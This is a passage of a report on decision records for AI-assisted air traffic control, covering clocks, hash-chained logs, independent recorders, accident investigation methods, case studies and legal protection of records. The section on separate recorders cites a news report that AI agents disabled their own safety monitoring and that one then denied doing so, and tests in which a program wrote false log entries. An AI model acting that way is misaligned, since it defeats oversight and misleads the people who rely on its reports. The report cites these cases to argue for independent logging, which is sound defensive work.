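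If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, the order of two recorded events is certain only when their recorded times are more than 2*e* apart. In the invented descent of flight 214, the controller's click and the outgoing message were 0.2 seconds apart, so each clock would have to be accurate to better than 0.1 seconds to establish their order. A tolerance of 0.05 seconds would be reasonable for a centre where people and software share control, and ordinary network time synchronisation within one building usually does better. The centre should also log each clock's measured error so that investigators can correct the times afterwards.

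### Order without clocks

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Leslie Lamport, 1978) showed how to establish much of the order of events on different computers without comparing their clocks. The method uses the order of events on each computer and the fact that a message must be sent before it is received.

In the example, the planner would notify the display when the climb goes out, and the display would notify the planner when the controller takes the flight back. Each computer numbers its own entries and records which entry prompted each one.

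| Computer | Entry | Event | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 311 | Sends the climb | |
| Display | 87 | Shows the new level | Planner 311 |
| Display | 88 | Controller takes the flight back | |
| Planner | 312 | Receives the takeback | Display 88 |

The planner must have sent the climb before the display could show the new level, and the entries show that the level was already on the screen when the controller took the flight back. The climb therefore came first, whatever times the clocks recorded.

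If the display had logged the takeback before it showed the new level, the links would show that the software had received no notice of the takeback when it sent the climb, and that the controller's screen did not yet show the climb when the controller took back control. The links would not show whether the climb or the takeback came first, but knowing what information each party had is usually more useful for judging the software or the controller than knowing which event came half a second earlier.

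*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype recorder of this kind for AI agents. Every entry has a counter, and entries for overlapping actions can share a tag, because the order in which a recorder receives events may not reflect what caused what. When one agent asks another to do something, the second agent's entry refers to the request in the first agent's log. A spoken clearance and its readback are naturally linked in this way, since a pilot cannot read back a clearance before hearing it.

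### How a hash chain works

Sequence numbers don't protect against a person who can edit the log, because that person can delete an entry and renumber the rest. A hash chain makes this much harder because each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. The hash function that computes the code works on text of any length. The same text always gives the same code, changing one digit gives a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same code.

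*NovaFabric* (2026) credits the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. The table applies it to the descent of flight 214. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| Entry | Content | Code of previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07:12.0, planner 4.2 displays the descent | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:07:31.2, controller 17 accepts | 7c1e | b09d |
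| 3 | 14:07:31.4, planner 4.2 sends the descent | b09d | 52fa |

Suppose someone at the service provider changes the time in entry 1 from 14:07:12.0 to 14:07:02.0 to make it look as though the controller had longer to check the proposal.

1. The code of entry 1 is now e3a8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.
2. To hide it, the forger puts e3a8 into entry 2. That changes entry 2, so its code becomes 19c4 and no longer matches the one in entry 3.
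3. The forger puts 19c4 into entry 3, and the code of entry 3 changes from 52fa to 8d70.
4. The chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 8d70. Anyone who kept a copy of 52fa can prove that the log has changed.

Deleting, inserting or moving an entry also breaks the chain. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a version in which each entry names its actor, so later changing "planner 4.2" to "controller 17" would break the chain.

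The protection depends on someone other than the operator holding the last code. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even if a log can only be added to, others must still trust the operator who runs it. That matters here because the service provider may have helped cause an accident. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their codes on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 for every 100,000 entries. They recommend this for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust, and accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for those who have. In air traffic control, the national accident investigation authority is an obvious candidate to hold the codes. A provider could send it one code every five minutes without disclosing any content, and a forger could then rewrite at most the last five minutes undetected.

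The prototype needed little computing time or storage, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. At the earlier estimate of 90,000 entries a day for a large centre, that is roughly four seconds of computing and 46 megabytes of storage a day.

### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since somebody outside received the code, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault left the controller's screen blank while the planner logged that it had displayed the proposal for 19.2 seconds, the chain would preserve the false entry.

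In a test, Dai and colleagues made a program write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The program's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

CEN's draft standard on AI logging defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain establishes neither, so a supplier who offered one as proof of integrity in that sense would be overclaiming.

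Careful reading alone is an unreliable way to find altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers to say whether each record was genuine. One AI model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Another caught 85% but suspected 42% of the genuine ones. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Comparing records with a second log, which the researchers kept outside the program, worked far better. In one set of tests it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The tests involved programming tasks and alterations that the researchers had designed, so the exact rates may not carry over to air traffic, but the advantage of having a second log to compare with probably does.

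### A recorder separate from the software

EASA's preference for a dedicated recorder is therefore sound. A program that keeps its own log may lose it in the software crash that investigators want to understand, and a program that is behind with its planning will probably be behind with its logging. Its log is also not independent evidence of what it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI's models had weakened safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one had then denied doing so. Ordinary faults can also produce false entries. A planner that logs "climb sent" when it passes the message to the data link computer will do so even if the message is never transmitted.

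The recorder should copy information as it passes between systems: radar and weather data going into the planner, proposals going to the display, the controller's clicks coming back, and messages going out to aircraft. If the planner instead sends the recorder a summary of its actions, the log contains only what the planner reported, even if it is stored on another machine.

Zhao calls an independent source of this kind a second writer. In the invented firm, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and a fourth is known only from the gateway that every outgoing email must pass. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

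Control centres already record radio and data link messages, which gives them a record of what reaches the aircraft that is separate from the planner's log. A computer could compare the two every night. A clearance that appears only in the planner's log may never have gone out, and one that appears only in the message recording may point to a gap in the log. People would need to check only the mismatches.

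An outside recorder cannot capture the options that a planner rejected internally. Investigators have only the planner's log of those options, but they can check it by rerunning the planner on the same inputs if a separate recorder has kept them.

A provider also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. If the software had to stop acting whenever nothing was recording it, a full disk could return thirty flights to one controller in a busy sector. It would be better for the planner's computer to store its entries until the recorder recovers, and to warn the technical staff. If that computer's disk fills up, the software could stop accepting new flights while it finishes with the ones it has.

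### Keeping the software as long as the log

Investigators can replay the descent proposal only if the provider has archived planner 4.2, its settings, the surrounding program, and supporting data such as aircraft performance tables and sector boundaries.

Zhao would confirm that a deployed AI agent is the documented one by checking the versions of its approval step and its rules for carrying out actions, as well as the version of its model. Bindschaedler and colleagues store hashes of the program and the software packages it loaded. These hashes can confirm that an archived copy is the right one but can't replace a lost copy.

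Many log entries can refer to the same version, so a provider can delete that version only after the last of those entries has expired. If planner 4.2 is in service from 1 March to 30 June 2027 and the provider keeps logs for two years, the archive must hold version 4.2 until 30 June 2029.

An update from the supplier does not prevent replay if the provider keeps the old version and a computer that can run it. When the software runs on the supplier's computers, replay depends on the supplier, who may withdraw the old version or change the model without changing its name. After such a change, a replay could produce a different proposal, and investigators might conclude that the log was false or attribute the difference to chance.

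A provider can detect unannounced changes to the model at little expense by running the same set of invented traffic situations every night and storing the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show roughly when the model changed. Only the contract can protect the provider if the supplier withdraws the model. It should give the provider a copy, or place one with a third party, before the software handles a real flight. A supplier who refuses both is a poor choice for any tool that proposes or sends clearances.

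### How long the record has to last

CEN's draft would require suppliers to keep logs until any irreversible harm can be "identified and attributed". Since planning software could contribute to a collision, the rule would also cover its logs from the many flights that land safely. Attributing a collision to the software would require a copy of it, so the rule makes little sense unless suppliers archive the software too.

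The system could apply the rule by keeping entries while the version that produced them is in service, plus a fixed period for faults to come to light, and by suspending deletion whenever somebody reports an event. Controllers could reasonably object that the archive would record years of their work, timed to a fraction of a second.

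## How investigators would use the record

After a loss of separation, investigators would need only a few minutes of that archive. Their purpose is to prevent the next event, not to assign blame. They should review the recording in a fixed order, because people who begin by asking what a controller should have done tend to settle on an answer before they have the facts.

### Building one timeline

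The first step is to secure the recordings, because many are kept for 30 days or less. The provider has to suspend deletion of the radio, telephone, surveillance and screen recordings and of the decision record, and keep a copy of the software that was running, with its settings. The people involved should give their own accounts before they see any of this material. The *Incidents Investigation Toolbox*, a collection of European members' practices published by CANSO, the service providers' trade association, advises this for written reports. It also suggests bringing those involved back when investigators reconstruct the event.

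Each fact then needs evidence. If a controller reports clearing a flight to a certain level, the voice recording should confirm it. Some facts, such as tiredness or a spoken agreement between colleagues, leave no physical evidence, and CANSO accepts that investigators must take these from reports and interviews. With a decision record, investigators would no longer have to rely on them to establish the origin of a clearance.

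Next, investigators correct the clocks and put everything on one time scale. If a recorder has no outside time source, they align it using an event that another recorder also captured. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident of January 2025, describes how investigators did this for the Army helicopter's recorder, which held no external time. They found the moment of impact in its rotor speed and acceleration data and matched it to the impact on the airliner's recorder.

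A single list of events can fail to show who knew what. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, reconstructed the events before that collision from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. If a control room uses planning software, the timeline needs a column for the software as well as for each person. Each column should show when information reached that person or program, which may be after it was produced.

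Investigators can then mark each decision with its actors and its basis, look for the points where a different decision would have changed the outcome, and ask why nobody made it. CANSO suggests asking whether the controller detected the conflict, had a correct plan to solve it, and carried out the plan correctly, and how the recovery went. Investigators can ask the same about software. After answering these questions, they often need more recordings.

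### The invented descent goes wrong

Suppose the controller in the earlier invented example accepted the planner's proposal to send flight 214 down to 35,000 feet, away from flight 680. The descent solved that conflict but caused another with a third flight, 905, which was heading west and climbing from 32,000 to 36,000 feet. The planner had ruled out 36,000 feet for flight 214 because of this oncoming flight, and chose 35,000 because it predicted that 905 would be level at 36,000 before the two met. But 905 was heavier than the standard weight the planner assumed, and it climbed at half the predicted rate.

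| Time | Flight 905 as predicted | Flight 905 in fact | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:07:00 | 32,000 feet | 32,000 feet | 905 begins its climb |
| 14:07:31 | | | Controller 17 accepts the descent for 214 |
| 14:09:30 | 34,000 feet | 33,000 feet | |
| 14:10:02 | | | 214 levels off at 35,000 feet |
| 14:12:00 | 36,000 feet | 34,000 feet | |
| 14:12:03 | | | The ground conflict alert begins |
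| 14:12:43 | 36,000 feet | 34,290 feet | Separation is lost |
| 14:13:00 | 36,000 feet | 34,400 feet | 905 passes 2 miles from 214 and 600 feet below it |

The entry for the descent lists flights 214 and 680 but not 905, because the planner found no conflict with 905. Investigators who searched the record only for decisions about 905 would miss the descent, the decision that mattered most. They need every decision about either aircraft involved and every earlier clearance still in force.

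### The counterfactual test

Investigators can apply the earlier definition of a cause to one decision at a time by asking whether the outcome would still have happened if that decision had been different. This is called the counterfactual test. CANSO defines contributing factors in much the same way.

To run the test, investigators choose one decision and specify an alternative. They keep everything before the decision as it was, then work out what would have followed from the alternative, including how other people and programs would have responded.

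| Decision changed | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposal | Left turn for 214 | No loss of separation. 214 stays at 37,000 feet, well above 905, and passes clear of 680 |
| Controller's acceptance | Controller rejects the proposal and does nothing else | No loss with 905, but 214 and 680 lose separation two minutes later |
| Earlier clearance for 905 | 905 stays at 32,000 feet | No loss |
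| Controller's later silence | Controller stops 905 at 34,000 feet | No loss. The flights pass with 1,000 feet between them |
| Planner's choice of wind forecast | A newer forecast | Replay gives the same proposal, and separation is lost as before |

The result of rejecting a proposal can depend on what the controller does instead. Rejecting this one and doing nothing would have replaced one loss of separation with another, while rejecting it and turning 214 would have prevented both. A report that states only that the controller "could have rejected the proposal" omits this difference. The options field helps because it lists alternatives that were available at the time, rather than ones identified months later.

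The test identifies decisions that made a difference, whether or not they were mistakes. The ordinary clearance for 905 to climb passes the test, and so would the decision to let 905 take off on time. Investigators therefore also need to ask whether changing decisions of this kind would make later flights safer. Keeping heavy aircraft low all day would not, but obtaining their real weights probably would.

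CANSO also warns against "counter-factual bias", where investigators slip from explaining what happened into describing what might have happened. This warning conflicts slightly with CANSO's own definition of contributing factors. Investigators can follow both if they first explain why each decision made sense to the person who made it, and only then test the alternatives, clearly marked as hypothetical.

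### Replaying the planner and counting the seconds

Investigators can run the test on the software by replaying its decision, rather than imagining the result. Suppose planner 4.2 proposes the same descent from its recorded inputs, but proposes the left turn when investigators replace the standard weight for 905 with the airline's. That would show that the planner proposed the descent because of the assumed weight.

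The corrected input should be something the planner could have had at the time. Investigators should not feed in the radar track of 905's slow climb, because the climb came after the planner's proposal. The airline's weight figure is a fair input because it existed and the provider could have asked for it. Investigators would then ask the provider questions such as why it had no arrangement to receive weights and whether anybody had assessed the risk of doing without them.

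Investigators can work out how long the controller had to act, though they can't replay the controller's decision. By 14:09:30, flight 905 was 1,000 feet below its predicted path, and the controller's screen showed its level. To keep 1,000 feet between the flights, 905 had to stop its climb at 34,000 feet, which it reached at 14:12:00. Flight 214 had taken 26.6 seconds to start moving after its data link clearance. If 905 responded as quickly, the controller had to send 905 the message by about 14:11:33, 123 seconds after 14:09:30.

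The NTSB cites a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to notice an abnormal event, depending on the kind. Tower work differs from work in an en-route centre, but the range suggests that a competent controller could miss a slow climb for two minutes, even if that seems a long time to a reader who knows which aircraft to watch. If the record also shows that the controller issued five clearances to other flights in that time, about twice the pace assumed earlier for a busy sector, it is easy to understand why nobody noticed 905.

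When the alert sounded at 14:12:03, 905 had already passed 34,000 feet and only 40 seconds were left. The controller would have had to reverse the climb, and both controller and crew would have had to react almost immediately. Investigators should not count this as a real opportunity to intervene just because an alarm was sounding. It would be better to act earlier in the sequence, by giving the planner actual aircraft weights and showing a warning on the screen whenever an aircraft falls well behind the climb that an accepted proposal depends on.

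### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev carried 60 passengers and nine crew, the Boeing carried two pilots, and all 71 died. Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre, run by the Swiss service provider Skyguide. One controller was working two positions while a colleague rested. Engineering work had removed the visual conflict alert from the screens and put the main telephone line out of use.

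| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The collision avoidance systems in both cockpits warn of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:24 | The system orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
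| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The recordings established the order of events and much of the Tupolev crew's reasoning. The controller told the crew to descend seven seconds before the machine ordered them to climb. One crew member pointed out that the system "says climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew followed the controller. Few recordings preserve the basis of a human decision so directly. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international rules on responding to these orders ambiguous, which helps to explain the crew's choice. Clarifying the rules is a remedy that doesn't depend on one crew's judgement.

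The German accident bureau, the BFU, published the official findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The evidence from the ground was more limited. The controller did not know what the collision avoidance systems had ordered. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, and the tape recorded the mistake but not the reason for it. The centre's computer also sounded a conflict alert about half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the room reported hearing it. An audio recording of the room might have shown whether the alert was audible there.

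Several decisions pass the counterfactual test. The collision would probably not have happened if the controller had acted a minute earlier, if the Tupolev had climbed, or if a second controller had been at the other position. The Boeing crew's decision to obey its collision-avoidance system also passes, because if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. SKYbrary's *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* notes that the Boeing followed its order and the Tupolev did not. This is not a reason for crews to ignore such orders, because the system protects both aircraft only if both obey.

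A decision record would have added little about the cockpits, because the flight recorders already held the orders and the conversation, but it would have added more about the control room. The display field would have shown that the visual alert was missing, and the entries would have shown which position the controller was using and when he had last acted on either flight. Recording the collision avoidance orders would also have helped, but only if the aircraft had sent them to the ground. In that case, showing them to the controller at once would have been far more useful than storing them.

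### The UK flight-planning failure, 2023

In the British failure of 28 August 2023, no aircraft came close to another, but software took the central decision alone. At 08:32, a NATS system that processes flight plans received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route contained two waypoints with the same three-letter name, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The software had to pick out the part of the route that crossed British airspace, but it confused the two waypoints and could not find a valid British section.

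Its designers had written it to stop when it met an error it could not resolve, rather than risk passing bad data to controllers, so it stopped. The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight data, but after that staff would have had to enter plans by hand, so NATS restricted traffic. Automatic processing resumed in the afternoon, about six hours after the failure. The independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority put the number of affected passengers at more than 700,000.

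The system's low-level logs contained the information that explained the failure from the first minute. They helped identify the flight plan once the manufacturer's engineers examined them, but NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. By then, standard recovery steps had failed, and an on-call engineer had needed to travel from home to the site.

In this report's terms, the software proposed, approved and carried out its own shutdown, under a rule that people had written years earlier. Nobody could have monitored the decision in the 20 seconds it took. A decision record would have held an entry such as "stopped at 08:32, no valid British section in this flight plan", with the plan attached. An engineer could have read this without the manufacturer's help, tested it by feeding the plan to a spare copy of the software, and removed the plan. The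 entry would not have shortened the engineer's journey, and it would have needed to be where the first person on duty would look.

The counterfactual test points to the stopping rule, because the other flights would have continued if the software had set aside the one plan it could not process and asked a person to check it. Stopping is still a defensible response to an unknown error, since a program that carries on may send controllers false information. The weakness was that the software stopped for one unusable plan just as it would for a fault that might corrupt them all.

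### Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, near Reagan National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so the two crews could hear him but not each other. The jet's crew had agreed to circle to runway 33, which took them across the helicopter's route along the Potomac River.

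The helicopter was flying under visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. There is then no minimum distance between the two aircraft.

| Time | Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:46:02 | 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet. The instructor on board reports it in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
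| 20:47:33 | 26 | The conflict alert begins in the tower |
| 20:47:39 | 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight. At about this time the jet's crew hears "Traffic. Traffic" |
| 20:47:42 | 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet |
| 20:47:44 | 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
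| 20:47:52 | 7 | The alert stops |
| 20:47:59 | 0 | The aircraft collide, and the alert resumes |

Comparing recordings from different places established facts that no single recording could have. On the tower's recording, the controller clearly told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. On the helicopter's recording, most of that instruction is missing because one of its pilots had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds. Poor reception had also removed the word "circling" from the first message about the jet. An investigator with only the tower's recording might have concluded that the crew had ignored the instruction.

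Investigators also used recordings to correct witnesses' memories. The tower supervisor recalled that in the last hour the controller was handling only one helicopter at a time. The NTSB counted five helicopters on his frequency 13 minutes before the collision, and five again about 90 seconds before it.

Nothing recorded what the instructor had seen. Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, each visible only as a point of light. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. It based this partly on how quickly he replied, and partly on his never pointing the jet out to the other pilot, although he had discussed other nearby traffic at length. An investigator could reason the same way about a controller who accepts a proposal within a second.

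The recordings don't show what made the controller act. He asked about the jet six seconds after the alert began, but recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. The alert may have had little influence on him, since five alerts had sounded in the previous 18 minutes and research cited by the NTSB estimates that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. Any of three calculations can trigger the alert, and it looks and sounds the same to the controller in each case.

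Much of the NTSB's analysis consists of counterfactual tests, some run as simulations. The jet's collision avoidance system gave only a general warning because it issues no orders to climb or descend so close to the ground. In simulations of the accident with a newer system that could give such orders at lower heights, the jet's crew received an instruction to manoeuvre and the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but this suspected factor turned out not to matter because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast.

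The answer can also depend on how investigators define the outcome. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a stretch of route with a maximum of 200 feet. At 200 feet, it might have passed under the jet. But even a helicopter at the correct height over the river's eastern shore would have had only about 75 feet of separation from a jet landing on runway 33. If the outcome to prevent is an unsafe pass, correcting the height would not be enough, and the route would have to change. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the placement of that route and the FAA's failure to review it first.

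A decision record would have helped most with the decision to combine the helicopter and aeroplane positions at 15:40, hours before the accident. The NTSB found that the positions should have been separate at the time of the accident and that enough staff were available. It could not find out why they had been combined, because changes to the tower's procedures in 2023 and 2024 had removed the requirement to log the time and reason. It recommended that towers record every such combination and the reason for it.

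The NTSB also gave the reason that dropping the requirement made supervisors less likely to consider the risk at all. Typing reasons would burden a controller issuing 75 clearances an hour, but a supervisor combines positions only a few times a shift, and typing a sentence each time takes almost no time.

The record could also have a separate entry for visual separation, showing that the controller delegated it to the helicopter's crew and naming flight 5342 as the aircraft to avoid. That entry would have been accurate but misleading, since the crew was probably watching a different aircraft. A field for missing readbacks would also be useful. The instructor's reply at 20:47:44 did not repeat the instruction to pass behind, and that omission was the only sign at the tower that he might not have heard it.

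A record of individual clearances would not have included the decisions behind the route. The NTSB received no evidence that the FAA had carried out the required annual reviews of the helicopter routes. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 4,067 occasions when a helicopter on one of two routes came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane. Investigators who studied only the last two minutes would have learned that the controller was busy and the pilot was mistaken, but would have missed the warnings from the previous seven years.

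### Attention and intention

A trace shows what happened, in what order and from which source, but investigators have to infer what a person noticed or intended. The NTSB used the aircraft the Washington controller was talking to as evidence of where his attention was. That is reasonable, because controllers usually look towards the traffic they are addressing. He was on the radio for 72 of the last 120 seconds, and the inference is much weaker for the other 48.

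Wording can hide how much of a finding is inference. CANSO advises investigators to avoid phrases such as "he became complacent" and to use words like "probably" where the evidence leaves room for doubt. The NTSB mostly follows the second rule, writing that separate positions "might" have produced a better warning to the helicopter. But it attributes the supervisor's reduced alertness partly to "his complacency" and partly to his long time on duty. The logs establish how long he was on duty, while complacency is a judgement about his state of mind. It also suggests no remedy that the long duty does not.

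Decision records could make this problem worse, because an exact figure such as the 19.2 seconds in the invented example is easy to mistake for a measurement of thought.

### When more than one cause was enough

The counterfactual test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose that, in the invented descent, the controller had already decided to send flight 214 to 35,000 feet and was typing the clearance when the proposal appeared. The controller would have sent the descent without the proposal, and would have accepted the proposal if they had not already decided on the descent. An investigator applying the test would therefore wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the loss of separation.

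The British failure was similar. If the main system had been switched off that morning, the backup would have received the same flight plan and stopped in the same way. Both ran the same software under the same rule, so they count as one cause in the test.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test to avoid this problem. Under the test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The planner's proposal, the controller's willingness to accept it and the slow climb of 905 form one such set. The controller's own idea and the slow climb form another. Both the proposal and the idea therefore count as causes, and the provider has two things to correct. If it fixed only the planner, a controller could still make the same mistake unaided.

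If changing one decision would have made no difference to the outcome, investigators can consider changing two at once. Ten decisions give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each needs an argument about what people would have done next. It makes sense to start with decisions whose basis fields would show the same input or rule, since these are the most likely to fail together.

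## Who may see the record and for what purpose

A record detailed enough to trace every cause of a loss of separation would also interest prosecutors, the controller's managers, an injured passenger's lawyer and rivals of the company that sold the planner. How freely controllers talk near a microphone and how openly they explain a mistake depend on which of these people they expect to see the record.

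### Safety investigations and other proceedings

Under Annex 13, ICAO's standards for investigating accidents, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts, regulators and employers may investigate the same event, but only separately. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes this division binding in its member states. Investigators there may not deal with blame or liability, and their reports must keep the people involved anonymous. Anonymity can protect those people from violence. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller who had been on duty.

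Investigators can immediately take control of any relevant recording, and they have free access to service providers' records even where confidentiality rules would otherwise apply. Anyone who provided air traffic control to the flight must preserve their recordings. In March 2026 ICAO approved a change to Annex 13 to make clear that investigators must get all evidence without restriction or delay. The change will apply from 23 November 2028.

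In the EU, investigators keep immediate and unlimited use of evidence that a court seizes. A judicial authority can delay a test that might destroy evidence for up to two weeks. Replaying planning software on a copy destroys nothing, so this delay should not apply.

### How far the protection goes

The European Union's regulation reserves voice recordings made inside control units, which include ambient audio, for safety investigations. Other recordings from those units may also serve "other purposes aiming at the improvement of aviation safety". A decision record is mostly text, so it would presumably get this weaker protection. A provider could then use it to study how well a tool works, but a manager could also use it to check one controller's competence, arguing that this improves safety.

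Annex 13 protects less than the EU text. It covers a cockpit voice recording whoever holds it, but a control unit's recordings only while the investigation authority has them. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) advises investigators to keep copies where possible and leave the originals with their source, so that courts and others can request them directly from the provider. The EU text does not limit protection to recordings the authority holds, though enforcement may be narrower than the text. In the United Kingdom, *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) penalise knowing breaches by investigators, officials and people who received records from them, but do not list a manager who misuses the provider's own copy.

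Both systems allow exceptions. A court or other designated authority can release a protected record if the benefit outweighs the harm to present and future investigations. Suppose that flight 905's crew had swerved to avoid flight 214 in the invented example, injuring a passenger, and that a prosecutor wanted the entry showing how long the controller had looked at the proposal. ICAO would have the authority proceed as follows:

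1. Identify the public interest behind the request, here the administration of justice.
2. Check whether the rules protect this record.
3. Send the prosecutor to the original source, here the provider, if it still has the record.
4. Establish that the case turns on a disputed fact that nobody can determine without the record.
5. Weigh the reasons for and against release, including the record's original purpose, the controller's consent, any way of hiding identities, and signs of gross negligence.

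The fourth step protects many kinds of record, but it is a weak safeguard for decision records. The prosecutor doesn't need the entry if the controller agrees that the proposal was on the screen for 19.2 seconds, but if the controller disputes this, probably only the entry can settle the matter, because a decision record is meant to capture facts that other recordings miss.

The argument against release rests on a prediction that people will stop cooperating. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), a judgment on journalists' requests for information about an airliner shot down over Ukraine, quotes the EU's reasoning that incident reporting depends on trust and therefore on strict confidentiality. A policy guide from IFATCA (2026) provides some direct evidence of reluctance. It advises controllers to make no written statement without a legal representative's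 advice, and tells member associations to warn controllers that prosecutors could use what they say to investigators.

That advice deprives investigators of the early, unprompted account they most want. The guide also recommends that controllers see all relevant recordings before they appear before an investigation board, which conflicts with taking their account first. It offers a partial solution by suggesting that controllers write brief personal notes soon after the event, before their memory changes, but mark them for their lawyer. If the law reliably kept such notes out of court, controllers could give them to investigators, then review the recordings, then answer questions.

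### Honest mistakes and gross negligence

Just culture is meant to encourage that kind of openness. The EU definition protects front-line staff and others for acts, omissions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Sources differ on where protection ends. ICAO leaves the meaning of gross negligence to national law. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 on incident reporting withdraws its protection when someone commits wilful misconduct, or seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails to take the care evidently required. IFATCA would send a controller to a criminal court only on proof of a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt, and leave other cases to civil law. The controllers convicted after Yaizu would probably not have been prosecuted under that rule, since nobody suggested they meant any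 harm.

When a controller works with software, much depends on how "obvious" is interpreted. The judgements below follow the EU wording, but a national court could interpret it differently.

| What the controller did | Likely judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a climb based on a wrong weight that no display revealed | Honest mistake | The risk was invisible |
| Accepted a proposal within a second, as most colleagues do | Honest mistake, and a fault in the organisation | The provider let the habit form |
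| Accepted a climb marked "Weight assumed" without asking the pilot | Usually an honest mistake | The warning was there, but the danger was not obvious |
| Rejected a sound proposal after misjudging another flight | Honest mistake | The controller was using the judgement the job requires |
| Accepted every proposal for an hour while watching a film | Gross negligence | Anyone trained for the job would see the danger |

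An investigator can ask whether a similarly trained colleague would probably also have accepted the proposal in one second. The psychologist James Reason called this the substitution test. People usually guess the answer, but a year of decision records could show that, say, nine in ten controllers in that sector accept such proposals within two seconds. The controller would then have good evidence that this was normal practice, and the provider would have a problem to fix. However, somebody would have to look at the colleagues' records.

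The record could also help a controller who overrode the software. IFATCA expects such a controller to be blamed if things go badly, but investigators can replay the traffic with the rejected proposal and see whether that proposal would have been safer. A provider should run the same check on overrides that went well, so that failures aren't the only overrides examined.

### Whether just culture needs extending

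In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both controllers active in IFATCA, argue that AI calls for a broader idea of just culture. They imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from a neural network and cannot find out the reasoning behind it. If something then goes wrong, the usual division between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour does not make clear who is to blame. They also point out that the definition of just culture measures people against their training, but controllers received no formal training in AI. They conclude that the organisation is responsible for the opaque system, and that engineers, testers and safety staff belong in the discussion along with controllers and pilots.

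They are right about the responsibility, but the existing definition seems to go further than they allow, because it already covers "other persons", which can include an engineer who set a margin too low. It also protects a controller without training in AI well, as they acknowledge, because a mistake about a neural network is commensurate with that lack of training. The definition is less useful for a responsibility gap, in which every organisation involved acted reasonably, because just culture determines whom to spare from punishment and doesn't help to find who must put the fault right.

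Training could also make the controller's position worse. Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether controllers should understand terms such as overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. A day's course on overfitting wouldn't enable a controller to detect it in a proposal during a busy hour, but a prosecutor could cite the course as proof that the controller knew the risk. Training should therefore cover what a controller can act on, such as which flights the tool predicts badly and what to do about them. Anyone judging a controller's mistake should ask whether the training enabled the controller to detect the particular error in the time available.

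### Objections to ambient recording

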